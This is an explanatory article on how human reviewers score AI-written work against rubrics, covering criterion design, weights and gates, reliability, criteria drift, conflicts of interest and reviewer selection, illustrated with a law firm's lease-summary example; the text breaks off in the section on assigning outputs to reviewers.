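# Scoring AI Outputs with Rubrics and Human Reviewers: How Reviewers Reach Consensus and How Scores Are Combined

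## What rubric scoring by human reviewers is

In rubric scoring, one or more people judge the quality of a piece of work against a written list of criteria, each worth a stated number of points, and the points add up to a score. Schools and examination boards have used it for decades to mark essays and projects. Organisations now also use it to evaluate work produced by artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as legal memos and spreadsheets.

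The *customer* commissions the evaluation and writes or approves the *rubric*, which lists the criteria, their points and the scoring rules. An *output* is one piece of work by the AI system. *Reviewers* (also called graders, raters or annotators) are the people who judge outputs against the rubric, and all those who judge the same output make up its *panel*.

Suppose a law firm is testing an AI assistant that summarises commercial leases. The firm wants to know whether the summaries are good enough for its clients, so it writes a rubric and asks three solicitors to apply it.

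### Why an answer key is not enough

If the firm wanted only the annual rent from each lease, it would not need solicitors to check the assistant's answers. A clerk could write down the correct figures once, and a program could compare the answers with them. A program cannot check a summary this way, because two good summaries of the same lease may have hardly a sentence in common, and a bad one may contain every correct figure alongside a clause that the assistant made up. Similarly, a program can match the name of the disease in a diagnosis but not the reasoning behind it, and a spreadsheet's total can be right even though one of its assumptions is absurd. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents a software framework for rubric scoring by AI models, calls such tasks "non-verifiable", meaning that no exact check by a program can settle whether the work succeeded.

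Both kinds of task appear in *FrontierScience* (2026), a test of AI systems on expert-level science. Each answer in its Olympiad set is a number, an expression or a short string, which a program can easily check, but this limits what the questions can be about. The Research set has more open-ended tasks, each with a ten-point rubric that gives credit for correct intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Seven points count as a success. An AI model applies the rubric because there aren't enough human experts, but the reason for having a rubric is the same as at the law firm.

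Outcomes cannot replace a rubric because they do not reliably show how good a piece of work was. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how lawyers judge AI-written legal work, explains that a strong brief can lose because of bad facts or a judge's preferences, and a weak one can win when the law plainly favours its side. Similarly, a lease summary that omits a dangerous repair clause does no visible harm unless the landlord invokes the clause, which may not happen for years, if at all.

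### The procedure

The customer begins by breaking "good" down into *criteria*, single lines that a reviewer can judge separately. In *PRBench* (2025), a collection of finance and law tasks with rubrics written by experts in those fields, each criterion had to cover exactly one aspect of the response and be something most readers would agree was true or false. Each criterion also has a *weight*, the number of points added to or subtracted from the score when an output meets it. The *PRBench* experts chose nonzero whole numbers from -10 to 10, with negative weights for criteria that describe faults. An independent expert then marked every criterion in each finished rubric "agree" or "disagree", which gave 93.9% agreement between experts on whether the rubrics were valid. That high figure concerns the wording of the rubrics, and two experts who accept a criterion as fair can still differ over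 whether a particular output meets it.

Next, the customer chooses reviewers who know the subject. Yang and colleagues recruited 51 practising lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience (median 10) and let them skip tasks outside their area of law.

Each reviewer then reads the output and gives a *verdict* on every criterion, usually "met" or "not met". Some rubrics use ordered levels instead, and Rao and Callison-Burch also include a "cannot assess" verdict for outputs that contain too little to judge. Reviewers work alone at this stage so that each verdict is separate evidence about the output. If a solicitor has already heard a colleague's opinion, their agreement is weaker evidence.

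When the verdicts on a criterion differ, the panel is split. The customer can settle the split by a vote, by discussion, or by *adjudication*, in which another reviewer, usually a more senior one, decides. The resulting single verdict is the panel's *consensus*. Not every evaluation has this step. Yang and colleagues generated so many versions of each piece of work that two lawyers seldom scored the same one, leaving few splits to settle. The researchers averaged the scores for each task and level of quality.

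Finally the verdicts become a score. For one complete set of verdicts the usual arithmetic, which Rao and Callison-Burch write out in general form, is:

score = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ) / W₊

Here n is the number of criteria, v is 1 if the output meets a criterion and 0 if it does not, w is the criterion's weight, and W₊ is the sum of the positive weights, which is the most an output can earn. Rao and Callison-Burch set the result to 0 if the penalties exceed the points earned.

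### The lease example

The firm's rubric for one lease summary has five criteria. Three of them need a word of explanation. The review date in C1 is the date on which the landlord may reset the rent. The break clause in C2 lets a party end the lease early if it gives enough notice. The repair liability in C3 is "uncapped" because the tenant must pay for repairs without any upper limit, something a client would certainly want to know before signing. Reviewers A, B and C judge the same summary alone and return these verdicts:

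| Criterion | Weight | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: correct rent and review date | +5 | met | met | met |
| C2: break clause and notice period | +4 | met | met | not met |
| C3: uncapped repair liability flagged | +3 | not met | met | met |
| C4: fit to send to a client unedited | +2 | met | not met | not met |
| C5: states a term that is not in the lease | -6 | not met | not met | met |
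| **Total (maximum 14)** | | **11** | **12** | **2** |

The maximum score is 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 14. Reviewer A's total is 5 + 4 + 2 = 11, Reviewer B's is 5 + 4 + 3 = 12, and Reviewer C's is 5 + 3 - 6 = 2. These are 79%, 86% and 14% of the maximum.

Reviewers A and B gave opposite verdicts on two of the five criteria, C3 and C4, but their totals are only one point apart because the differences almost cancelled out. Reviewer C's low total comes mostly from C5, without which it would have been 8. C5 is a question of fact. Either the summary contains a term that is not in the lease, and A and B overlooked it, or it does not, and C misread one of the documents. C4 is a matter of judgement, because two careful solicitors could notice the same things on the same page and still disagree about whether it is ready for a client.

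The grid above covers a single output. The data from a whole evaluation form a three-way table, with outputs along one side, reviewers along another and criteria along the third, and one verdict in every cell. One summary, three reviewers and five criteria make 15 verdicts; if the same panel judged forty summaries against these criteria, there would be 600. In practice an analyst would store them as a long list with one verdict to a row:

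| Output | Reviewer | Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary 1 | A | C5 | not met |
| Summary 1 | B | C5 | not met |
| Summary 1 | C | C5 | met |
| Summary 2 | A | C1 | … |

Keeping the data in this form lets the firm compare the rows for one output and one criterion to see where its solicitors disagree. It can also follow one solicitor through all forty summaries to see whether that person marks more harshly than the others, or follow one criterion to see what the assistant keeps getting wrong. None of this is possible with only the totals 11, 12 and 2. However, many evaluations have a separate rubric for each task, as in the study by Yang and colleagues, so only outputs for the same task share a set of criteria.

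### Other ways to judge the same work

The firm's rubric is an example of *analytic* scoring, in which the reviewer gives a separate verdict on each criterion. In *holistic* scoring the reviewer keeps all the criteria in mind but gives one overall mark, say 6 out of 10. The education researcher James Popham drew this distinction in ASCD's *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), an article for schoolteachers, where he gave a rubric three parts: the criteria, a description of each level of quality, and a choice between analytic and holistic scoring. (By a strict standard the lease rubric is only a checklist, because it has no levels of quality to describe. People who evaluate AI systems use "rubric" for both.)

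A holistic mark is quicker to give, but the firm could not tell from a 6 whether the summary had lost marks over the break clause or over clumsy prose, or whether two solicitors who both gave a 6 had noticed the same faults. Analytic scoring, however, gives no credit for qualities that nobody thought to list. Yang and colleagues point to persuasive force and strategic judgement as qualities that experienced lawyers recognise in a document but find hard to specify in advance. The firm's rubric partly allows for this by including C4, "fit to send to a client unedited", which is a small holistic judgement within an analytic rubric.

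In both kinds of scoring, the reviewer judges each output on its own. In *pairwise comparison*, the reviewer reads two outputs for the same task and chooses the better one. Yang and colleagues had their lawyers do both rubric scoring and pairwise comparison on 30 legal tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection belonging to the legal AI company Harvey. Each lawyer saw three outputs per task. On some tasks, the lawyer scored each output against an expert-written rubric, with points for substance, structure and style and deductions for faults such as invented material. On the others, the lawyer chose the better output in each of the three possible pairs. Scoring an output took a median of 4.73 minutes, and comparing a pair took a median of 1.92 minutes.

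Choices between pairs do not add up to a score directly. The usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output X a strength θ (theta) and assumes that

probability that X beats Y = e^θ(X) / (e^θ(X) + e^θ(Y))

Two outputs of equal strength each win half the time, and an output one unit stronger than the other wins about 73% of the time. An analyst finds the strengths that best fit the reviewers' choices. Adding the same amount to every strength changes none of the probabilities, so the scale has no natural zero. From comparisons alone, the law firm could learn which of two assistants writes better summaries, but not whether the better one is good enough to use or how often it invents a lease term. Those are probably the questions that matter most to a firm that has to answer to its clients.

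### Origins in educational testing

The method comes from the marking of school and university work. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed, in *A Scale For Measuring the Merit Of English Writing*, that examiners judge compositions against a series of specimens that increased in merit in equal steps. A year later Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott reported that teachers gave widely different marks to the same English script. They expected marks in mathematics to vary less but found that they varied even more, as Meadows and Billington recount in a review of research on marking; some teachers had taken the script's untidiness into account and others had ignored it. The word "rubric" originally meant the red headings in books that monks copied by hand (*ruber* is Latin for red). According to Popham's ASCD article, specialists who scored student compositions began to use it for their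 scoring rules around the 1970s.

### Reliability and validity

Educational testing also supplied the two standards for judging a set of scores. *Reliability* is how far the scores would stay the same with other reviewers or on another day. *Quantifying marker agreement* (Bramley, 2007) describes the usual way to think about error in a mark, which is to imagine repeating the whole assessment many times and ask how much one person's score would vary. For the law firm, that means imagining many new panels of solicitors each scoring the same summary.

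The variation can be very large when reviewers have no common rules. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 readers grade 300 essays by college freshmen on a nine-grade scale. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. Ninety-four percent of the essays received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and every essay received at least five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, where 1 means that their grades rose and fell in perfect step and 0 means that they had no linear relation. The researchers deliberately left the readers to their own standards, so the study describes grading without a rubric and doesn't show how well a rubric works. Random variation and personal taste accounted for more than half of the differences in grades, but the researchers also found substantial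 agreement on merit and five "schools of thought" that explained most of the systematic differences in standards.

*Validity* is how far the scores reflect the quality that the customer wants to measure. High reliability does not guarantee it. If the firm scored summaries by counting their words, every reviewer would get the same number, but it would be almost useless for judging the legal content. The lease rubric could fail in a less obvious way if the lease forbids subletting and the summary leaves this out. No criterion covers subletting, so all three solicitors could agree on all five criteria and the score would still be too high.

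Low reliability, however, does damage validity. *Item level examiner agreement*, a Cambridge Assessment paper on school examinations, explains that when examiners disagree, nobody can assume that the same mark from two of them means the same thing. A summary that gets an 11 from Reviewer A might be quite different in quality from one that gets an 11 from Reviewer C.

If the firm had hired only Reviewer B, it would have recorded 12 points out of 14 and might well have bought the assistant. With only Reviewer C, it would have recorded 2 and probably sent the assistant back. It hired all three, and it can average their totals, take the median, or put each criterion to a vote. These methods give three different numbers, so the output's score depends on which one the firm uses.

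## The rubric and the customer who writes it

The firm should review its questions before choosing how to combine the verdicts. Reviewer A found that the summary failed to flag the tenant's uncapped repair liability (C3) but still marked it "fit to send to a client unedited" (C4). Reviewer B found all the legal points in order but marked it unfit. A seems to have read C4 as a question about presentation, B must have disliked something in the wording or layout, and Reviewer C may have objected to the lease term that C thought the assistant had made up. If so, the three solicitors answered different questions, and averaging their verdicts or taking a vote would not fix that.

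### What makes a good criterion

A good criterion deals with one matter, as in *PRBench*. It describes something a reviewer can observe and lets the reviewer decide from the output whether it is met. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that drafts and refines rubrics. The program's rules also require each criterion to have an explicit pass condition and to be usable without consulting an outside document or another criterion.

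C4 breaks all of these rules. "Fit to send" covers accuracy, completeness, wording and layout at once. It doesn't define how much editing is too much, so solicitors may disagree about whether a summary with a misplaced comma passes. It also overlaps with the rest of the rubric. A summary with the wrong rent is unfit to send, so a strict reviewer would withhold 2 points for C4 on top of the 5 for C1.

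To repair C4, the firm could ask its solicitors what made them say yes or no, and turn their answers into separate criteria. Suppose they mention two things, missing clause numbers and text that the assistant had left unfinished:

| | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Old C4 | Fit to send to a client unedited | +2 |
| New C4a | Gives the lease's clause number beside every term it reports | +1 |
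| New C4b | Contains no unfinished text (blanks, drafting notes, broken sentences) | +1 |

Two solicitors would seldom disagree about either of the new criteria, but a summary could meet both and still be unfit to send, for instance because it mentions the repair liability only in its last line. The firm could therefore keep the old C4 as an unscored question. When a solicitor answers "unfit" for a summary with full marks, the rubric probably leaves something out.

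C1, "correct rent and review date", has a different fault because it combines two facts that the reviewer has to look up in the lease. "States that the rent is £84,000 a year" would let the reviewer decide from the summary alone. The firm would need a new figure for every lease, though, and should say that "£7,000 a month" also counts. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's test of AI systems on professional work, uses this kind of wording throughout. Each criterion states the expected value, the tolerance or the property that the reviewer should find. This wording wouldn't work for C5 because nobody can list in advance every term that an assistant might invent, so the reviewer needs to have the lease open.

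### Levels, weights and gates

A met-or-not-met criterion gives no credit for half an answer. Reviewer C marked C2 (break clause and notice period) as not met, but the summary may have described the break clause correctly and got only the notice period wrong. The firm could instead give C2 three levels: 0 if the summary omits the break clause, half marks if it describes the clause but omits or misstates the notice period, and full marks if it gets both right. With a weight of 4, these are worth 0, 2 and 4 points. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend a small number of levels, each with a description of what the reviewer would see at that level. They also allow unordered categories, such as "too short", "about right" and "too long", as long as the customer assigns a value to each. The drawback of using three levels is that reviewers can disagree about two boundaries instead of one.

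Some customers use a plain numerical scale and have to choose its range. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students score the same 150 items three times, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The reliability of the students' average score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953. The small dip on the 0–10 scale came mostly from the six men, whose reliability as a group was 0.836 on that scale and about 0.90 on the other two. The women's reliability hardly changed. With only six people in each group, the difference may be due to who happened to take part. Agreement between the students' average and that of six AI models varied a little more, at 0.853, 0.805 and 0.840.

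Averaging twelve people's scores also hides much of the noise. A single student's reliability would be only about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63, by the standard formula for converting a panel's reliability into one member's. The students could use fractions on every scale, so a student who wanted to give 74 out of 100 could write 3.7 out of 5. The study therefore compares ranges of numbers, and doesn't test whether levels with written descriptions work better than bare numbers or a choice between "met" and "not met".

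Customers use weights to show how much each criterion matters, but there is no agreed way to set them. Tkachenko and colleagues label each criterion critical, major or minor, worth 5, 3 and 1 points. Singh and colleagues let experts choose weights from 1 to 5, and the experts gave a 5 to only 4.7% of criteria. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) weights every criterion equally. Even with equal weights, a subject with six criteria counts six times as much as a subject with one. If the law firm splits C1 into a rent criterion and a review-date criterion and leaves both at +5, it unintentionally doubles the importance of the rent clause.

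The firm could have avoided a negative weight by reversing C5 and awarding 6 points to a summary that states no term absent from the lease. A blank page would then earn 6 points out of 20 because it invents nothing, whereas with C5 at -6 it earns 0 out of 14. The drawback of the negative weight is that "met" now means the summary has a fault, so a tired reviewer may tick the wrong box.

If an invented lease term makes a summary useless to the firm whatever else it gets right, no deduction is large enough, and C5 should be a *gate*, a criterion that decides pass or fail regardless of the other points. A gate needs more careful wording than an ordinary criterion because it can fail a summary on its own. As worded, C5 would fail a summary for inventing a right to end the lease, but also for calling the premises a "shop" when the lease says "retail unit". The firm might limit the gate to invented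 terms that change what a party must pay or may do. It must also say in advance whether one reviewer's verdict is enough to fail a summary, since only reviewer C thought the assistant had invented anything.

Rubrics should have few gates. Patel and colleagues also report a strict score that treats every criterion as a gate. An AI grader judged that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria on an average question but met all of them on only 49.6% of questions. Singh and colleagues chose not to report such a score. Their rubrics have 71 criteria on average, so one missed detail or one grading mistake would fail a whole piece of work.

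Criteria can also depend on one another. If the firm adds "states the last date on which the tenant can give notice", a summary with the wrong notice period will almost certainly get that date wrong too, and lose points twice for one mistake. In *MKA*, 29.5% of criteria list others that they depend on, but the grader judges each one separately and the links don't affect the score. This is simple and keeps the verdicts independent, but it counts some errors more than once. School examiners often avoid this by giving credit for a later step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake. The firm could do the same by accepting any date consistent with the notice period in the summary, but the reviewer would then need to read two criteria together, which Tkachenko and colleagues advise against.

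### From draft to frozen version

The customer's first draft usually comes from the task. The firm would go through its instructions to the assistant and write at least one criterion for each thing they ask for. *FinProBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on financial work, checks all its draft rubrics for this. The firm would then add criteria for what a competent solicitor expects without being told. The work is slow, and the professionals who wrote the *MKA* tasks spent three to eight hours on each, including collecting the files, doing the task themselves and writing a justification for the criteria.

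The next step is to try the draft rubric on real outputs. *FinProBench* has evaluators apply its draft to work known to vary in quality, then rewords or removes criteria on which agreement is low. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI systems on building financial spreadsheets, tries out each criterion separately. For each of 109 criteria, the task writer prepared one spreadsheet that clearly met the criterion, then altered it so that it clearly did not, in a way that a grader would notice only by looking closely. The graders were AI models, but a law firm could test its solicitors the same way by changing the notice period in a good summary from six months to three and checking which of them notice.

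These trials test only the criteria the customer has already written. To find missing criteria, Tkachenko and colleagues have one AI model write a response that satisfies the whole rubric. A second model, which sees only the task and the response, then looks for what is still wrong or absent. The firm could similarly ask a trainee to write the worst summary that would still score 14 out of 14. The trainee would soon discover that no criterion requires the summary to mention the ban on subletting.

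A trial also turns up criteria that every output meets. Tkachenko and colleagues would leave these out because they take time and cannot separate good work from bad. In *MKA*, four earlier AI models all passed 6,396 of the 14,284 criteria (45%) in at least two of three attempts. Singh and colleagues left these criteria out of their headline score but kept them as a separate check that newer models had not lost old abilities. The law firm should keep such criteria too, because it wants to know whether the assistant is safe to use, and getting the rent right still matters even if the assistant has always done so.

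When the trial no longer leads to changes, the customer freezes the rubric by giving the text a version number and recording that number beside every later verdict. The verdicts A, B and C have already given belong to version 1. With forty summaries available, the firm might use ten for the trial and keep the other thirty unseen by anyone involved in the drafting.

### Criteria drift

The trial is necessary because people often do not know what they want until they have seen some outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) named this problem *criteria drift*. In the study, nine people who build software with AI models used a tool for writing automatic checks. The AI's task was to pick out well-known people, companies and other named things from tweets and describe each in a sentence. The participants thought aloud for up to 40 minutes as they chose criteria, with suggestions from the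 tool, and marked outputs good or bad.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five changed what their existing criteria meant. For example, two participants required everything the AI picked out to be a proper noun. At first they failed any output with a single exception, but after seeing how often exceptions occurred, they wanted to require only that *most* be proper nouns. One of the two kept giving bad marks to outputs they no longer thought were bad, to stay consistent with their earlier marks. Another participant, unsure whether to accept a name that came from a hashtag, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

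Nine volunteers working on one simple task cannot show how common drift is, and they were setting their own standards, which reviewers with a finished rubric are not supposed to do. But others have seen drift too. Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, interviewed eight practitioners who had to write criteria for news headlines before seeing any. One struggled to write any criteria, and the participants said they needed several rounds of revision. They also tended to start with accuracy and think about style later, so a rubric that a customer freezes after one round may barely cover style.

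*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after reading outputs, which raises the question of whether they had discovered what they really cared about or were reacting to peculiarities of the few outputs in front of them. A criterion based on such peculiarities would be of little use on the next batch, so the law firm has good reason to hold back thirty summaries. If a criterion that seemed vital in the trial never affects a score among the thirty, it was probably a reaction to one odd summary.

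Drift is useful while the customer is still working out what to ask, and harmful once the scores count. Suppose the firm has scored ten summaries when it decides that C3 should require the words "no upper limit" and not merely a mention of repairs. The ten old scores and the thirty new ones would then measure slightly different things, and the assistant might seem to have got worse in the meantime. How much work it takes to put this right depends on the change:

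| Change to the rubric | What to do about outputs already scored |
|---|---|
| New weight | Recalculate the scores from the existing verdicts |
| Criterion removed | Recalculate without it |
| Criterion reworded | Discard the verdicts on that criterion and collect new ones |
| Criterion added | Collect verdicts on it for every earlier output |

If the firm has stored each verdict separately, it can reword C3 and collect only 30 new verdicts, one from each of three solicitors on each of ten summaries, instead of collecting all 150 again.

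Freezing the text does not entirely solve the problem, because the two participants with the proper-noun rule reinterpreted it before they changed any words. An explicit pass condition leaves less room for reinterpretation. Their change was also suspicious because it lowered the standard to fit what the AI was producing. That may have been sensible if the original rule was too strict, but a customer should ask whether it would make the same allowance for a human trainee.

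### How much the rubric affects the verdicts

Singh and colleagues had three experts in the field independently judge one AI-produced piece of work for each of 50 *MKA* tasks, without knowing which model had made it. Any two experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. The researchers say they expected this because the criteria are objective checks of facts, such as computed values and required fields.

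They also showed the experts only the criteria with weights of 3 to 5, about half of the total, and removed some redundant criteria that high-scoring work had passed. Removing the redundant criteria probably made agreement harder, since people seldom disagree about an obvious pass. The effect of leaving out the low-weight criteria is less clear, as these may include matters of formatting and taste on which experts differ. The result is still striking, but it shows a customer what happens when reviewers compare work with answers that somebody has already written down. If one of those answers had been wrong, all three experts might well have agreed on the wrong verdict.

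Patel and colleagues had the experts write the rubrics as well. They gave three people with experience of grading at business schools the same ten questions about business cases, along with the instructor's solution to each. For each question, the graders each wrote a rubric before seeing an AI model's answer and scoring it. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two graders' rubrics for the same question differed by an average of 3.6 criteria. Only 14 of the 30 pairs of scores (46.7%) were within ten percentage points of each other. The scores for one answer ranged from 0% to 100%.

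Nobody in this study scored an answer with a colleague's rubric, so we can't separate the effect of writing different criteria from the effect of applying them differently. The study also used only ten questions. However, the graders all had the same model solution, which should have made their rubrics more similar. They were also tolerant of differences. When they compared their own rubrics with ones written by an AI model, they judged 96% of the pairs either closely aligned or different but still valid. If several rubrics for one task can all be reasonable, an output's score depends partly on who wrote the rubric.

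Some rubrics are worse than others, though. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of AI responses for which people had already recorded which was better, and had experts write a short rubric for each task. Two human evaluators then chose the better response in 100 of the pairs. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The evaluators were right 92.0% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61.0% with rubrics written by Google's Gemini model.

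The researchers chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer or looked more polished, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary work. They give no figure for evaluators without a rubric, so it is unclear how much the good rubrics helped and how much the bad ones misled. The AI models in the study are also older than those Singh and colleagues tested a few months later, so a current model might not write equally poor rubrics.

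The bad rubrics in *RubricBench* were often very specific. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so a response that assumed 3% passed and one that asked for the rate failed. For another task, a generated rubric required a particular software library that the user had not asked for.

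The common advice to make criteria more specific does make agreement easier, as the *MKA* result suggests, but a criterion can be specific about the wrong thing, and a list of specific criteria can be incomplete. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics do not catch false or irrelevant material outside the list, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no criteria may miss much of the quality of creative writing. It is safer to specify the result the reader needs and leave open how the output achieves it. For example, "tells the tenant that there is no upper limit on repair costs" is a better criterion than "contains the word 'uncapped'", although reviewers would agree more often on the second.

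Examples and background information may help reviewers without narrowing the criteria. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found that adding them to a rubric generally brought AI graders closer to human ones on student essays and on responses to instructions, while more complex rubrics tended to do the opposite. The effect varied by grader. On one set of essays, the edited rubric increased agreement between people and OpenAI's GPT-4o on all five qualities it covered, but reduced agreement between people and Meta's Llama on three of them. More importantly for the law firm, only the AI graders received the edited rubrics, so the study does not show that the same edits make people agree with one another. Huynh and colleagues cite an earlier study of human graders, by Wu and Quinn (2017), in which concrete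 examples improved accuracy specifically for people who lacked knowledge of the task. Experienced property solicitors may therefore gain less from examples than trainees would.

### The customer's double role

The customer is usually the best person to write the rubric. The law firm knows, for example, that many of its clients are small shopkeepers whom a large repair bill could ruin, which an outside expert in property law would not know. But the firm also has an interest in the result. A partner who has already signed a contract for the assistant will want it to pass, and a solicitor who fears being replaced by it may want it to fail. Either could get the result they want by choosing which lines to include and how much each one counts, even if every line is fair.

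Google DeepMind had this double role with *MKA*, since it was responsible for the rubrics and its own Gemini 4 Carbon was one of the four AI systems it compared. Gemini scored 54.3% on the headline measure, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 56.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The company took several precautions. Professionals with at least five years' experience wrote the tasks, and a second expert in the same job reviewed each one. The AI grader came from OpenAI, to avoid favouring Gemini, and a separate company, Artificial Analysis, runs the public leaderboard. But Google DeepMind still chose to test work that depends on seeing images, and it keeps the 200 tasks private, so outsiders can inspect only ten other examples. The paper also thanks Gemini 4 Carbon for helping to design the benchmark. None of this means that the rubrics favour Gemini, but readers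 have to trust the company about much that they can't check.

A law firm can take similar precautions more cheaply. The simplest is to write the criteria before seeing the outputs to be scored, as the experts did in *RubricBench* and the graders did in the business-school study. Criteria drift makes it hard to write a good rubric without seeing any outputs, so the firm should test its draft on summaries of other leases, preferably from more than one assistant. It should also fix the pass mark before scoring begins and record every later change with the reason for it. A partner who wants to reduce the penalty for invented terms after seeing the scores would then at least have to explain why in writing.

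A second author also helps. In *RubricBench*, two people wrote each rubric separately, and a senior reviewer combined the two versions, keeping only the criteria that both supported and dropping those that seemed subjective or inessential. This guards against one person's favourite concerns, but it can also remove an important point that only one author thought of. Two solicitors from the same firm may also share an interest in the result. Hiding the outputs from an author doesn't help much if they have used the assistant for months and already know that it tends to overlook bans on subletting.

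An outside solicitor would be more likely to notice that the rubric leaves out subletting. But how many points subletting should get compared with repairs depends on what the firm's clients need, and the outsider would have to rely on the firm to know that.

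## Who the reviewers are and how they are chosen

A law firm choosing people to review a lease summary may look for knowledge of the subject, skill at applying the rubric, or similarity to the summary's eventual readers. One person seldom has all three. The clients who will rely on the summary, for example, know what they need from it, but few of them could tell whether it describes the lease correctly.

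Suppose a lease makes the tenant pay for all repairs without limit, and the assistant's summary says only that the tenant has "full repairing obligations". The firm asks three people whether the summary meets C3, which requires it to flag the uncapped repair liability. A partner with twenty years in property law says yes, because she knows the phrase implies there is no limit. A paralegal (someone who does legal work without being a qualified solicitor) who has trained on the rubric says no, because the summary never mentions the lack of a limit. A client who runs a bakery also says no, because he thought the phrase meant he should mend whatever he broke.

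The partner knows the most law but gives the least useful verdict, because she fills in from memory what the summary leaves out. She would probably do better than the other two on C5 (states a term that is not in the lease). If the summary invented a right to leave after one year, she might find that odd and look for it in the lease. The paralegal would catch the error only by checking every statement against the lease, and the client would probably be pleased with the term and keep reading without checking it.

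The baker cannot represent all the firm's clients either, since some of them may be supermarket chains with their own lawyers. Only a group can represent the readers, and the customer has to decide which differences among those readers matter. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful social media posts about US elections, asked reviewers for their political orientation, which could easily affect what a person considers harmful.

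The firm can use different kinds of reviewer for different tasks. Solicitors could judge C5, while a few clients read the summary and answer the question "What is the most you could have to pay for repairs?" If the clients answer wrongly, the summary has failed, even if the partner likes it.

### From credentials to removal

Most customers look first at reviewers' credentials. In *Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2026), finance professionals valued a fictional company with help from ChatGPT. To grade their reports, the researchers hired valuation experts through the freelance marketplace Upwork. These graders had a median of 18 years' experience, compared with four for the professionals they graded. A reviewer with that much experience probably knows the subject, but experience is weak evidence that they will patiently apply a 101-part rubric, as these graders had to.

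On crowd-work platforms, where many people do small tasks online, customers often rely on a worker's record instead. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* admitted only workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who had "Master" status, more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95%. Such a record shows that earlier customers accepted the work, though some may not have checked it closely.

What people say about their own expertise is even weaker evidence. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 80.8% for locally recruited students. The student pilot was small and the difference was not statistically significant, but the self-declared experts showed no advantage.

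The next step is a qualifying test on outputs with known verdicts. The firm could take twenty accurate summaries and have a senior solicitor insert an invented term into ten of them. It should count caught inventions and false alarms separately. If it used ordinary summaries and only one in ten contained an invention, a candidate could score 90% on C5 by never reporting one, without reading the summaries.

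Ten planted faults are still rather few for telling candidates apart. With a pass mark of eight, the firm would turn away about 32% of candidates who catch 80% of such faults in the long run, and admit about 17% of those who catch 60%.

The choice of test items matters too. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of people labelling quotations with AI assistance, took its four test questions from examples on which earlier annotators had agreed very strongly. The test is fair because hardly anyone would dispute the answers, but a candidate can pass it by paying attention and may still be poor at difficult cases.

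Practice with feedback teaches reviewers what the customer means by the rubric. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) gave people eight practice questions before they graded school essays. After scoring each practice essay, the graders saw the score that experts had given it. The partner who accepted "full repairing obligations" might need only one example like this to see that C3 is about what the summary tells the client. The practice summaries should be different from the ones in the test, because candidates could otherwise pass by remembering the answers. The firm can also repeat the test after the practice, since some people who fail at first will have misunderstood a single criterion.

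Even good reviewers get tired or careless, so the customer can hide check items among the real outputs. If the firm slips three summaries with planted errors into a batch of thirty, a solicitor who misses all three has probably stopped reading the leases. The firm could also test consistency, without needing a known answer, by showing a solicitor the same summary twice, some days apart.

Finally, the customer removes reviewers who fail too many checks, which can be expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* had to disregard 23 of its 41 crowd workers because of inattention and poor work, but still had to pay them. This raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33, more than the $68.75 paid for the same number from the students.

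The firm should decide before the work starts how many checks a reviewer can fail before being removed, and whether to discard that reviewer's earlier verdicts. Otherwise a partner who likes the assistant may find reasons to remove whoever gave it low marks. The firm should also re-examine any check item that several good reviewers fail, because the "known" verdict may be wrong.

### Who reads which output

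The simplest assignment is for every reviewer to read every output. With three solicitors and the thirty summaries that the firm kept back from the trial of its rubric, that means ninety readings. The firm can save time by having everyone read a few of the same summaries and dividing up the rest:

| Assignment of 30 summaries | Readings per solicitor | Total readings | Solicitors per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
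| Everyone reads everything | 30 | 90 | 3 |
| 6 shared, 24 divided among pairs | 22 | 66 | 3 on six, 2 on the rest |
| 6 shared, 24 divided among individuals | 14 | 42 | 3 on six, 1 on the rest |

*iRULER* (2026) presents an AI tool for revising writing against a rubric. Two English tutors rated 96 essays for the study. Both rated the same 24, and each rated another 36 alone. This took 120 readings instead of the 192 needed for both tutors to rate every essay, and the researchers used the 24 shared essays to estimate how well the tutors agreed.

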